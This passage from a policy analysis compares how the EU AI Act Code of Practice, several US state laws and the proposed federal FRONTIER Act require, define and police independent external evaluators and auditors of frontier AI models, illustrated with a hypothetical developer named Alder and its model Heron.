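- what the evaluators reported, if their reports are available and confidentiality allows it;
- how Alder searched for an evaluator for loss of control, and why it failed to appoint one.

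The wording of the last duty is ambiguous. The Code requires this justification "if no independent external evaluator was involved", and Alder could argue that it involved three. That reading would defeat the purpose of assessing each risk separately, so the AI Office would probably reject it. If Alder had relied on Heron's similarity to Egret, a separate clause would have required it to justify the comparison.

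Alder doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. If the AI Office considers Alder to be acting in good faith, Alder can send the full report 15 business days late, on July 5, after submitting a shorter one. The shorter report must explain why Alder considers Heron safe enough to release but doesn't have to describe the failed search. The AI Office might therefore learn the details of the search three weeks after the release. It will have known about the model itself for longer, because the Act requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computation threshold or of knowing that it will.

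The public may learn less about external evaluators under the Code than under SB 53. The Code requires a public summary of the Model Report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary doesn't have to mention external evaluators.

That autumn, Alder releases a cheaper version, Heron Mini, which scores lower on every benchmark and has the same safeguards. Alder can use Heron as the reference model and skip external evaluation for all four risks, including loss of control, for which no outsider tested Heron. A company that fails to find an evaluator for one model can thus avoid outside testing of the next.

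If Heron lost its status as a safe reference model on November 1, for instance after a serious incident, Alder would have six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it had skipped for Heron Mini.

### How the wording changed

Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the chapter. Their first draft, from November 2024, called for sufficient independent expert testing before release but did not specify how much was sufficient.

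The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. One would have required them to obtain outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before release, unless the model was sufficiently safe.

The final chapter has ten commitments, and the expectation is now in an appendix. It is just as binding on signatories there, because a measure in the main text requires them to follow the appendix. But the task is narrower, because the final text requires outsiders only to evaluate the model. An outsider assessing systemic risk could have questioned whether Alder had considered the right dangers or set sensible limits.

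The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They didn't name this clause, but it involves both. The Act lets a company choose between internal and external testing, so a code that always required external testing would have gone beyond the law it was meant to implement. Without the exception for companies that search for an evaluator and can't find one, a shortage of evaluators could also have blocked a model's release and let the few qualified firms charge very high prices.

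The best argument for stricter wording is that a company under pressure to release a model judges whether its own search for an evaluator was good enough, and the AI Office may check only afterwards. The exception also becomes easier to use as evaluators become scarcer. The chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the Act's computation threshold within a few years. If the Commission doesn't raise the threshold, many more companies could be looking for the same evaluators.

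The drafters could have required companies to tell the AI Office as soon as a search for an evaluator failed. This would have taken companies little effort and given the AI Office time to suggest an evaluator or question the terms on offer. Forbidding release without an evaluator would have been too strict while the market for evaluators was so small.

### Who has signed, and what the others must show

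The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the voluntary Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to its objectives, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025). Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code until a European harmonised standard exists. Such a standard would give providers more certainty, because the law would presume that those who followed it had complied with the duties it covered.

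A signatory that skipped an external evaluation without a valid exception would break its commitment under the Code but might not violate the Act. It could still try to prove that its internal testing satisfied Article 55, but it would have lost the easiest way to show compliance, and the Commission might doubt the rest of its evidence.

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so the expectation of external evaluation applies to it too. Many of the other signatories are smaller firms that may never develop a model with systemic risk.

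Meta has not signed. It called the Code too restrictive, according to TechInformed, which also noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories. Alibaba and DeepSeek are still not on the Commission's list.

Companies that haven't signed the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. They have to explain why their methods are adequate, but they aren't required to use an external evaluator. A non-signatory could point to Recital 114 and argue that its internal tests were just as rigorous. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such companies compare their measures with the Code's, which would make the absence of an outside evaluator obvious.

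Signing the Code has practical advantages. *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a summary of the guidelines by the law firm BCLP, says the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. These benefits may persuade a company to accept outside testing that the Act doesn't clearly require, but they would matter little if the Commission rarely investigated or fined anyone.

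### What changed in August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. During that year, the AI Office treated signatories that hadn't yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A signatory still arranging its first external evaluations therefore faced little risk of being penalized.

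Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for a model provider is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

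The AI Office's first formal requests for information included a set on safety and security that covered independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives August 24.

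The requests show that the AI Office takes the subject seriously, but they aren't evidence that any company broke its commitment, and they don't show how often signatories have used the exceptions. Information on the use of exceptions would be in the Model Reports, which companies send to the AI Office and don't have to publish in full. The AI Office has also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that evaluators need (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). Clearer criteria would make it harder for a company to claim that nobody suitable had applied.

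Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that urged the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years". This seems especially true of the failed-search exception, because its limits depend on what the AI Office accepts as a proper search. If the Office accepts one company's late call for evaluators on poor terms, other companies will have little reason to do better.

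The Commission can also send in its own evaluators, whether or not a company has signed the Code. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model, after consulting the AI Board, either to assess compliance when the documents it has requested aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. An official alert from the Act's scientific panel is one likely reason for such an investigation. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission may appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do the evaluation, and may demand access to the model and its source code. A provider that refuses access risks a fine. The Commission must also adopt detailed rules on how it selects and involves these experts. The power to send in evaluators could correct some of the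 weaknesses in Appendix 3.5, since a company can't choose these evaluators or avoid evaluation by failing to find one, but the AI Office must first decide that a model is worth investigating.

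## What would the proposals now before lawmakers add?

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company kept its promises. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, licensed outsiders would also judge whether the largest companies' precautions are good enough. The bill would override much of the state law on frontier models. In November 2026, Governor Newsom's administration recommended that California require outside testing. As of early December 2026, neither proposal was law.

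### Who would need an outside check under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. Two more members of each party co-sponsored it, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computation threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations. But it would sort developers by AI spending as well as revenue, and it would create two kinds of outside check.

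| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Large frontier developers: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Very large frontier developers: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Question | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are its framework and safeguards good enough? |
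| Who may do it | Any competent third party without a financial interest in the developer | An independent verification organization licensed by the Department of Commerce |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |

A very large developer would need both. The figures include the revenue and spending of affiliated companies.

Suppose Alder had $80 million in revenue over the past three years and spent $1.4 billion of its investors' money on developing AI. The bill would treat it as a large frontier developer, though no state law would. A company that had $600 million in revenue last year and spent $900 million on AI over three years would need an auditor in Illinois but not under the bill. Spending is probably a better guide than revenue to which companies are building the most capable models, since a laboratory can train a dangerous model before it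 has many customers.

The compliance audit copies much of the Illinois wording, including "substantially complied" and the detailed assessment of internal controls. It is slightly narrower, because the auditor would check the developer's conduct only against its framework. If Alder skipped a promised test and then claimed in its transparency report to have run it, the federal auditor would have to report the skipped test but not the false claim.

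The bill does more than Illinois law to prevent empty frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. These might require staff to reword any question that a model refuses, in which case Alder could no longer rely on asking ten questions once each. But the auditor wouldn't have to check whether the framework met the requirements. For a developer that is large but not very large, the Under Secretary's staff would do that.

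### What counts as an acceptable risk

The IVO would assess whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois act contains such a standard.

The bill gives no formula, but the obvious way to apply the test is to multiply the size of each outcome by its probability. Suppose Heron will probably bring society $40 billion in benefits over a year, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping cause an epidemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so Heron passes. If the chance is 1 in 200, the expected loss is $50 billion and Heron fails.

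An IVO would find it very hard to tell those two cases apart. It could measure how often attackers get past Heron's filter, but the chance of an epidemic also depends on how many people want to cause one, whether they have a laboratory, and what else might stop them. Two honest IVOs' estimates of that chance could easily differ by a factor of five.

The test also lets a more useful model be more dangerous. If Heron's benefits rose to $60 billion, the 1 in 200 chance would become acceptable, even though the people who died in an epidemic might never have used Heron. Once the benefits outweigh the risk, the test doesn't require further precautions. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, a $5 million repair that halved it would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion, yet Alder could pass without making the repair. The "reasonable care" standard in SB 1047 would probably have required it.

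One argument for the test is that any law allowing companies to build frontier models accepts some risk, and this bill at least states the trade-off. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing expert organisations rather than writing detailed technical standards into law. That is an advantage because testing methods change every year. But the IVOs would need more guidance than the definition gives them, and most of it would have to come from the Under Secretary, who must set minimum requirements for assessments.

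Those rules would also have to specify how much testing an IVO must do. The bill defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, and doesn't expressly require the IVO to test a model. Applicants for a licence must propose benchmarks and methods, so the drafters evidently expected some testing. Without a firm rule on testing, an IVO could rely heavily on the developer's own results.

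### What would happen after a bad report

Suppose Alder has grown into a very large developer, and on March 1 its IVO reports that Heron's filter is too weak. The IVO must send the report to Alder and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Alder can't redact it first. By March 15, Alder must tell the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. By March 31, Alder must send the Under Secretary that opinion with a summary of the findings, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

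The federal government would therefore learn much more than Illinois will. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could also demand the IVO's supporting material. The public could not obtain any of this through a freedom of information request. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they considered too broad.

Alder would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day if it withheld the documents or denied the IVO access, but the bill sets no penalty for the weak filter itself. The Under Secretary's regulations, which don't exist yet, would have to specify when corrective action is mandatory, so the strength of the scheme depends heavily on them.

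An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified had inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This is a sensible incentive to be frank, though it might also encourage IVOs to recommend every conceivable precaution to protect themselves.

If an IVO found that inadequate safeguards posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could be imprisoned for up to ten years.

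The drafters should tighten the definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" behind this power. It reads "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself defined as a risk, not a harm. Read literally, the definition makes any catastrophic risk that a model poses today imminent, even if nobody expects a disaster for years.

### What would happen to state laws

The bill would forbid states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as examples of laws the clause targets, which would weaken any argument a state could make that "new" protects laws already on the books.

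California's register of auditors would probably survive, because AB 1405 places its duties on auditors, not developers. States could also keep general consumer protection laws and rules that protect children.

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. The argument has some merit, since a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and would gain little from several audits of the same conduct. But the ban covers every AI developer, including those too small for the federal audit, so no state could require an audit of the company in the earlier example that spent only $900 million.

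The bill's timing would create another gap. Its ban on state laws would take effect on enactment, but developers would have a year from then to hire a compliance auditor. If the bill became law on December 1, 2027, it would cancel the Illinois audits a month before they began, and no developer would need an auditor under the bill until December 1, 2028.

The wait for an IVO could be much longer. Very large developers would have to hire one within a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with room for a client. This avoids the mistake in SB 1047, which required audits before the state had written the rules for them. However, the bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but not for granting the first licence. An administration that disliked the scheme could delay that licence indefinitely while the ban on state laws stayed in force.

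### From the June draft to the November rewrite

The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the FRONTIER Act as the legislative text for one part of a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Trahan released that 269-page draft in June 2026, and it also dealt with the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

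Under the US House of Representatives' draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would have both audited a developer's compliance and assessed whether its framework was adequate. The news site ArcaMax reported that large frontier developers would have undergone this check twice a year, and that the results would have gone to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would also have licensed the IVOs.

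The July bill separates the two jobs, letting ordinary auditing firms do the compliance work and reserving the scarcer IVOs for the biggest developers. But it doesn't require anyone outside government to judge lower-tier developers' frameworks.

OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, a spokesperson told CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). CBS News describes the provision as requiring an independent organisation to decide whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough. OpenAI's support for this provision is a larger concession than its support for the Illinois audit, which lets the company set its own standard.

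Trahan has since begun to change the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her new version would override only less stringent state laws. It would also widen the duty to report incidents. Companies that let AI systems do most of the work of building new models, a practice called recursive self-improvement, would have to disclose the practice and have it audited. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

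Her change to the clause on state laws would make the federal rules a minimum, but it would also start arguments about which law is stricter. The Illinois audit covers more of a developer's duties than the federal compliance audit, but the federal bill has heavier penalties and adds the IVO assessment. The new text should specify whether courts must compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

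Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, as Lau and colleagues report, so Trahan will have more allies when the new Congress meets in January. She will have to reintroduce the bill then if the current Congress doesn't pass it. The Democratic majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so any version would in practice need President Trump's consent.

### What California's report recommends

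Newsom's administration released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on November 18, 2026. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. One was Gillian Hadfield, whose proposal for regulatory markets resembles the early versions of SB 813.

The central recommendation in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) is that the state, rather than companies, should set baseline safety standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Under SB 813, by contrast, hiring an independent verification organization is voluntary, and there is no standard of acceptable risk.

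Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reported. If the state required safeguards to stop nearly all attempts to get help with a biological weapon, an IVO might set a limit of 1 success in 100 attacks of a specified kind. Heron's original filter, which failed 9 times in 100, would then break the state's rule even if Alder had made no promises about it.

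Because IVOs would start testing during training, they could also catch dangers that arise before a model's release.

The summaries differ on who would have to comply. The Governor of California refers to standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. The legislature would have to choose between them. The narrower version makes more sense, because continuous outside testing would heavily burden a company whose models can't do much harm.

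The report also addresses how evaluators get work. At a California Senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described evaluators as "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations itself and have the power to revoke the licence of an IVO that isn't independent or competent enough. If officials chose Alder's evaluator, it would no longer need to please Alder to get the next job, but it might want to please the officials.

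A less convincing proposal would add a surcharge to the fees that companies pay auditors. The money would support CalCompute, a planned public cloud service that would give more people access to computing power for AI. A 5 per cent surcharge on a $2 million evaluation would raise $100,000. But a developer that paid for more testing than the law required would also pay a larger surcharge. A fee based on a developer's revenue or computing use could raise the same amount without making extra testing more expensive.

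Newsom had also asked the agency to consider embedding evaluators in laboratories, but neither the governor's summary nor the CalMatters article mentions a conclusion on this. Testing throughout training would require access to unreleased models, but an evaluator might get that access remotely through a secure connection.

The report also proposes giving officials the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

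These recommendations will bind developers only if the legislature turns them into law. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, but Newsom will soon leave office. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". That promise doesn't include compulsory testing, which may be harder to pass because California's legislature has often removed audit clauses. Anthropic welcomed the attention to independent evaluation.

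Congress could also stop California from requiring developers to undergo outside testing, as the original FRONTIER Act would. That bill might still let the state set safety standards and order shutdowns, because neither clearly falls within the three areas it closes to the states. California could then set rules for Heron but could not require Alder to let an IVO check Heron against them. Trahan's version would avoid this result if a court considered California's law at least as stringent as the federal one.

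### Government review and voluntary audits

Lawmakers could also use government reviewers instead of private ones, and the American AI Security Act would make government review mandatory. A government reviewer has access to secret intelligence and doesn't depend on the developer for its income. But it has to recruit from the same small group of experts as the IVOs, usually at lower salaries, and a new administration can cut its budget or change its priorities. Licensed private evaluators spread that risk among several organisations, but the government still needs people who know enough to supervise them.

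The United Kingdom has public testers, but they have no legal right to test models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in regulation, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models and the independent verification of safety claims.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 instead relies on voluntary outside audits. Companies can start these without waiting for legislation or agency rules, and the experience could help improve a later law. But because the audits are voluntary, a company can choose a lenient auditor, narrow the questions or drop the audit when it would be most embarrassing. If Alder announced an audit that never took place, California might be able to sue under SB 53's ban on false statements. But if Alder cancelled the audit and admitted it, the accord would give nobody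 the power to make the audit continue.

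## When does the law count an evaluator as independent and qualified?

A company that can choose its own auditor may choose a friendly one, so most of these laws restrict who may do the work. Their tests differ, so a firm can pass one and fail another. For example, a large firm that owned a few Alder shares would probably fail the Illinois test of independence and pass the European one.

| Law | Independence | Competence | Official approval |
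|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | State rules would ensure "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" | "Best practices for auditors" | Left to state rules |
| Illinois act | Neither side may have "a financial interest in the other party" | "Demonstrated competence to perform the audit" | None |
| AB 1405 | No interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence or objectivity | The team must "collectively possess" the necessary skills | Registration, without an exam |
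| SB 813 | "No operational or management dependence" on the company assessed | "Sufficient technical expertise" | Designation by a state agency |
| EU Code | "No financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company | "Significant domain expertise" and experience of model evaluation | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A compliance auditor may have no financial interest in the developer | A compliance auditor must be competent | Federal licence, for IVOs only |

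### Interest, dependence and impairment

The Illinois act forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", but auditors usually use the term to mean an ownership stake or a loan. It can't include the audit fee, because the act expressly allows the developer to pay one. The ban applies in both directions, so Alder couldn't hire a firm in which it had invested. There is no minimum, so even one share would rule out an auditor. But the ban names only the developer and the auditor, so it is unclear whether an auditor may own shares in Alder's parent company.

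The EU Code instead requires that an independent evaluator not depend on the company, its subsidiaries or its associates, and that it be free from the company's control in reaching conclusions, according to the glossary reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. A firm with $40 million in revenue and $5,000 worth of Alder shares wouldn't depend on Alder in any ordinary sense, but a firm that owned no shares and earned $7 million of its $10 million revenue from Alder would. Illinois would probably reject the first firm and accept the second.

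SB 813 closely resembles the Code's definition, but the text from CalMatters omits the word "financial" from the ban on dependence. An independent verification organization (IVO) must instead make sure that financial relationships don't affect its judgment, and may accept payment at "reasonable market rates". This rule is more realistic in an industry with only a handful of large customers, but an IVO could then earn most of its income from one developer. The Government Operations Agency could still set a limit, because SB 813 only lists what the agency must consider when it writes the criteria.

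AB 1405 has the broadest test. In the version from CalMatters, it covers any financial, commercial, job-related or other tie that people could reasonably expect to weaken the auditor's independence or objectivity. That could include shares, heavy reliance on one client, a joint research project or a marriage. Such a broad test is hard to apply with certainty, since people may disagree about whether owning 100 shares would affect anyone's judgment. Reasonable pay for the audit is not "by itself" a forbidden interest under the act, but a critic could still argue that a firm with only one client is not independent.

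### Fees, earlier work and recent jobs

Suppose Alder offers an auditor $500,000 but will pay $200,000 of it only if the auditor finds that Alder has substantially complied. Illinois forbids this, because a developer may not make any payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results. SB 813 treats such terms the same way. AB 1405 and the EU Code don't mention fees that depend on the result, but a bonus for a good report would almost certainly fail their general tests. Under all of these rules, an auditor can still hope that Alder will hire it again next year, which could be worth much more than $200,000.

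Only AB 1405 expressly forbids auditors to "evaluate the auditor's own work". The ban covers any system, process, control or assessment that the auditor materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. If a firm wrote Alder's procedure for approving releases, it could not later audit that procedure. The firm would probably overlook its own mistakes, and reporting them would embarrass it. The ban has no time limit, but it doesn't stop the firm from auditing something else at Alder.

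Illinois may reach a similar result indirectly. Its audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants' standards in the United States require independence and treat reviewing one's own work as a threat to that independence. However, the act doesn't specify which standards apply to an auditor who isn't an accountant.

AB 1405 also bars a firm from assigning someone to an audit if, in the preceding 12 months, she worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, or took a material part in it. If Alder's head of model testing left on March 31, 2029 to join an audit firm, the firm couldn't assign her to audit Alder's testing until the end of March 2030, but it could do the audit with other staff. The ban wouldn't apply to a former Alder employee who had no material role in the testing.

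The rules are looser for auditors who move to a client. During an audit, the people conducting it may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments meant to "further restrict the revolving door". The legislature removed the 12-month wait before the final vote. An auditor can therefore apply to Alder as soon as its audit ends, and may have had that job in mind while writing the report. A waiting period would reduce this temptation, though it might also discourage specialists from becoming auditors in a field with few employers.

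### Skill, security and official approval

Illinois requires an auditor to have experience "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Read literally, this requires a firm to have hired experts before, but not to put one on Alder's audit. A firm that sent only generalists might still fail the broader Illinois test of "demonstrated competence" if the audit raised technical questions. A 2025 California clause, since dropped, would have avoided the gap by requiring a safety expert on every team.

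AB 1405 applies its qualification requirement to the people assigned to the audit as a group. A lawyer who understands SB 53 and an engineer who understands Heron's filter could qualify together, even if neither could do the audit alone.

The EU Code gives the most detail. An external evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk as well as experience of conducting model evaluations. For evaluation teams in general, the Code lists several indications of expertise:

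- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

One of these can be enough. A virologist with a PhD would have relevant expertise, but she would need a colleague who had evaluated models before. The experience requirement keeps out amateurs, but it also favours established firms, because a newcomer has to get its first experience elsewhere, for instance by testing models that anyone can download.

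The EU Code also requires evaluators to have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols". Evaluators who need confidential business information must agree to protect it. In California, an IVO can lose its designation over a security lapse. AB 1405 has no security requirement. Earlier versions barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, but the enacted text leaves this to contracts and other law.

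In Illinois and under the EU Code, the developer first judges whether an assessor qualifies, and a regulator may later disagree. California's register doesn't solve this problem, since auditors can register without a test of skill. But AB 1405 lets the Government Operations Agency adopt further professional standards on independence and competence, which registered auditors would have to follow. SB 813 requires approval before a firm can call itself an IVO. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a similar federal licence. Approval in advance would also help developers. Alder, for example, wouldn't have to worry that a regulator might reject its assessor after the work was finished.

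### Four assessors apply to Alder

Suppose four assessors want to work for Alder:

- Lantern is a nonprofit that tests models. It charges no fee, but Alder gives it $400,000 worth of free credits for using Heron.
- Corvid is a testing firm that also sells Alder advice.
- Hale & Moss is an accounting firm that has just hired six AI specialists.
- Nadia Brandt leads a team at a small auditing firm. She left Alder's safety department 14 months ago and still holds $300,000 worth of its shares.

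The likely answers differ by law. The first two columns concern compliance audits, and the last two concern assessments of a model's risks.

| | Illinois act | AB 1405 | SB 813 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern | Probably independent, perhaps not qualified | Depends on its reliance on the credits | Depends on its reliance on the credits | Yes, if the credits are only for the evaluation |
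| Corvid | Probably yes | Not for its own work, otherwise doubtful | Agency's decision | Depends on its income from Alder |
| Hale & Moss | Probably yes | Yes, if it follows its profession's rules | Only with a sound method for assessing risk | Doubtful until it has evaluated models |
| Brandt's team | Unclear | Probably no | Probably no | Unclear |

Lantern's credits don't rise in value when Alder prospers, so they probably aren't a financial interest under the Illinois act. Lantern would have more difficulty showing, under that act, that a group that tests models can also audit a company's compliance. Under the EU Code, credits for the evaluation itself can't disqualify Lantern, because the Code requires companies to give evaluators an adequate computing budget. But if Lantern also used Alder's credits for its other research, and losing them would force it to end half its projects, it would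 depend on Alder operationally. That would count against it under both the Code and SB 813. Under AB 1405, an outsider might reasonably expect the same dependence to impair Lantern's judgment. Lantern could remove most of the doubt by accepting credits only for its work on Heron.

AB 1405 would stop Corvid from auditing Heron's filter if Corvid had designed it. If Corvid had advised only on the locks at Alder's offices, the question would be whether the business relationship was large enough to affect its judgment. An outsider might well think so if Alder paid $3 million a year for advice and $500,000 for the audit. The Illinois act has no rule on advice, although an unpaid invoice for $1 million might count as a financial interest, because Corvid would lose money if Alder went bankrupt. The EU Code sets no income threshold for dependence, but Corvid would have trouble denying its dependence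 if 60 per cent of its income came from Alder, and little trouble if the share were 2 per cent.

The Illinois rule on "employing or contracting" suits Hale & Moss well, though one month's experience of employing AI specialists may not be enough. In California, the firm can follow its profession's rules instead of AB 1405's own standards when it does attestation and assurance work, in which an accountant gives a formal opinion on somebody else's claims or controls. If one of the six specialists had left Alder only four months earlier, the profession's rules on former employees would apply for that work, and the act's 12-month ban wouldn't apply directly. The EU Code is harder for the firm to satisfy, because it requires experience of model evaluation and doesn't make clear whether the specialists' work for previous employers counts as the firm's.

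Brandt has waited long enough to satisfy AB 1405's rule on former employees, but her shares would probably still disqualify her team. Alder might argue that Brandt holds the shares, not her firm. That argument is weak under AB 1405, whose test includes any relationship that could impair the auditor's objectivity. It is stronger in Illinois, where the ban covers the "third party" that Alder retains, which is Brandt's firm. The Illinois act also requires the audit report to list the personal conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it, so the legislature must have expected some people with conflicts to take part. Read this way, the act would let a shareholder sign Alder's audit as long as the report disclosed her shares. A court might reject that reading because the act requires an "independent audit". If Brandt worked alone, she would be the third party, and the ban would clearly apply.

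Under the EU Code, much depends on how important the shares are to her. She depends on Alder financially if they are most of her savings, but she may not if she is rich. Even then, the evaluator would need a suitable policy on conflicts of interest. She could sell the shares, but she might not find a buyer if Alder is a private company. Her firm could more easily choose another leader.

The compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act would raise many of the same questions as the Illinois audit, since the auditor's independence depends on financial interest in both. For the IVO assessment, the Under Secretary would settle many of these questions in advance through licensing decisions.

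### Independence in form and in fact

Auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in form, which they usually call independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if she reaches the conclusion the evidence supports, whatever the client wants. She is independent in form if she has no ties that would make a well-informed outsider doubt that she would do so. Brandt might report every fault she finds at Alder despite her shares. Another auditor with no shares, no past job there and no other clients in the industry might soften his report because he dislikes arguments.

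AB 1405 covers independence in fact by requiring "independent, objective, and impartial professional judgment", and the EU Code's rule against company control has a similar purpose. But a regulator can check a share register much more easily than an auditor's motives, so rules on form are worth having even though they exclude some honest evaluators and admit some weak ones. They also help readers decide whether to trust an audit they can't check themselves.

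The hardest problem for these rules is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose Alder pays its auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor expects to keep the job for five more years unless it writes a harsh report. A harsh report would cost it $10 million in future fees. A lenient report may have a 1 in 20 chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $50 million in lost clients and lawsuits. The expected cost of leniency is therefore $2.5 million, much less than the cost of a harsh report. This calculation is simplified, since many auditors care about doing honest work. But the ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove the incentive, because the auditor can expect a harsh report to end its contract without Alder ever saying so.

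Defenders of this arrangement usually point to the auditor's reputation. A developer pays for an independent report partly so that others will believe it, and they won't believe a firm known for approving everybody. Reputation is a poor safeguard against catastrophic risk, however, because nobody may ever find out that an audit was lenient.

Under the laws adopted so far, developers hire their own evaluators, but the report that Newsom's administration released in November 2026 suggests that California consider assigning evaluators itself.

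### What financial-audit law adds

Financial auditing has the same problem and far more rules to control it. In a California Legislature analysis, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office supported her bill, AB 1405, by comparing AI audits with financial audits, which it said had improved transparency and reduced risk in capital markets. But AB 1405 adopts only some of the rules that govern financial audits.

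The main US rules followed the collapse of Enron, an energy company, in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron the year before and about $27 million from other services to it. A strict audit would have put both at risk. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress imposed several controls on the auditors of public companies:

- **An oversight board.** The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers audit firms, sets standards for their work and can punish them.
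- **Inspections.** The board examines a sample of each firm's audits. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year, and other firms that audit public companies at least every three years.
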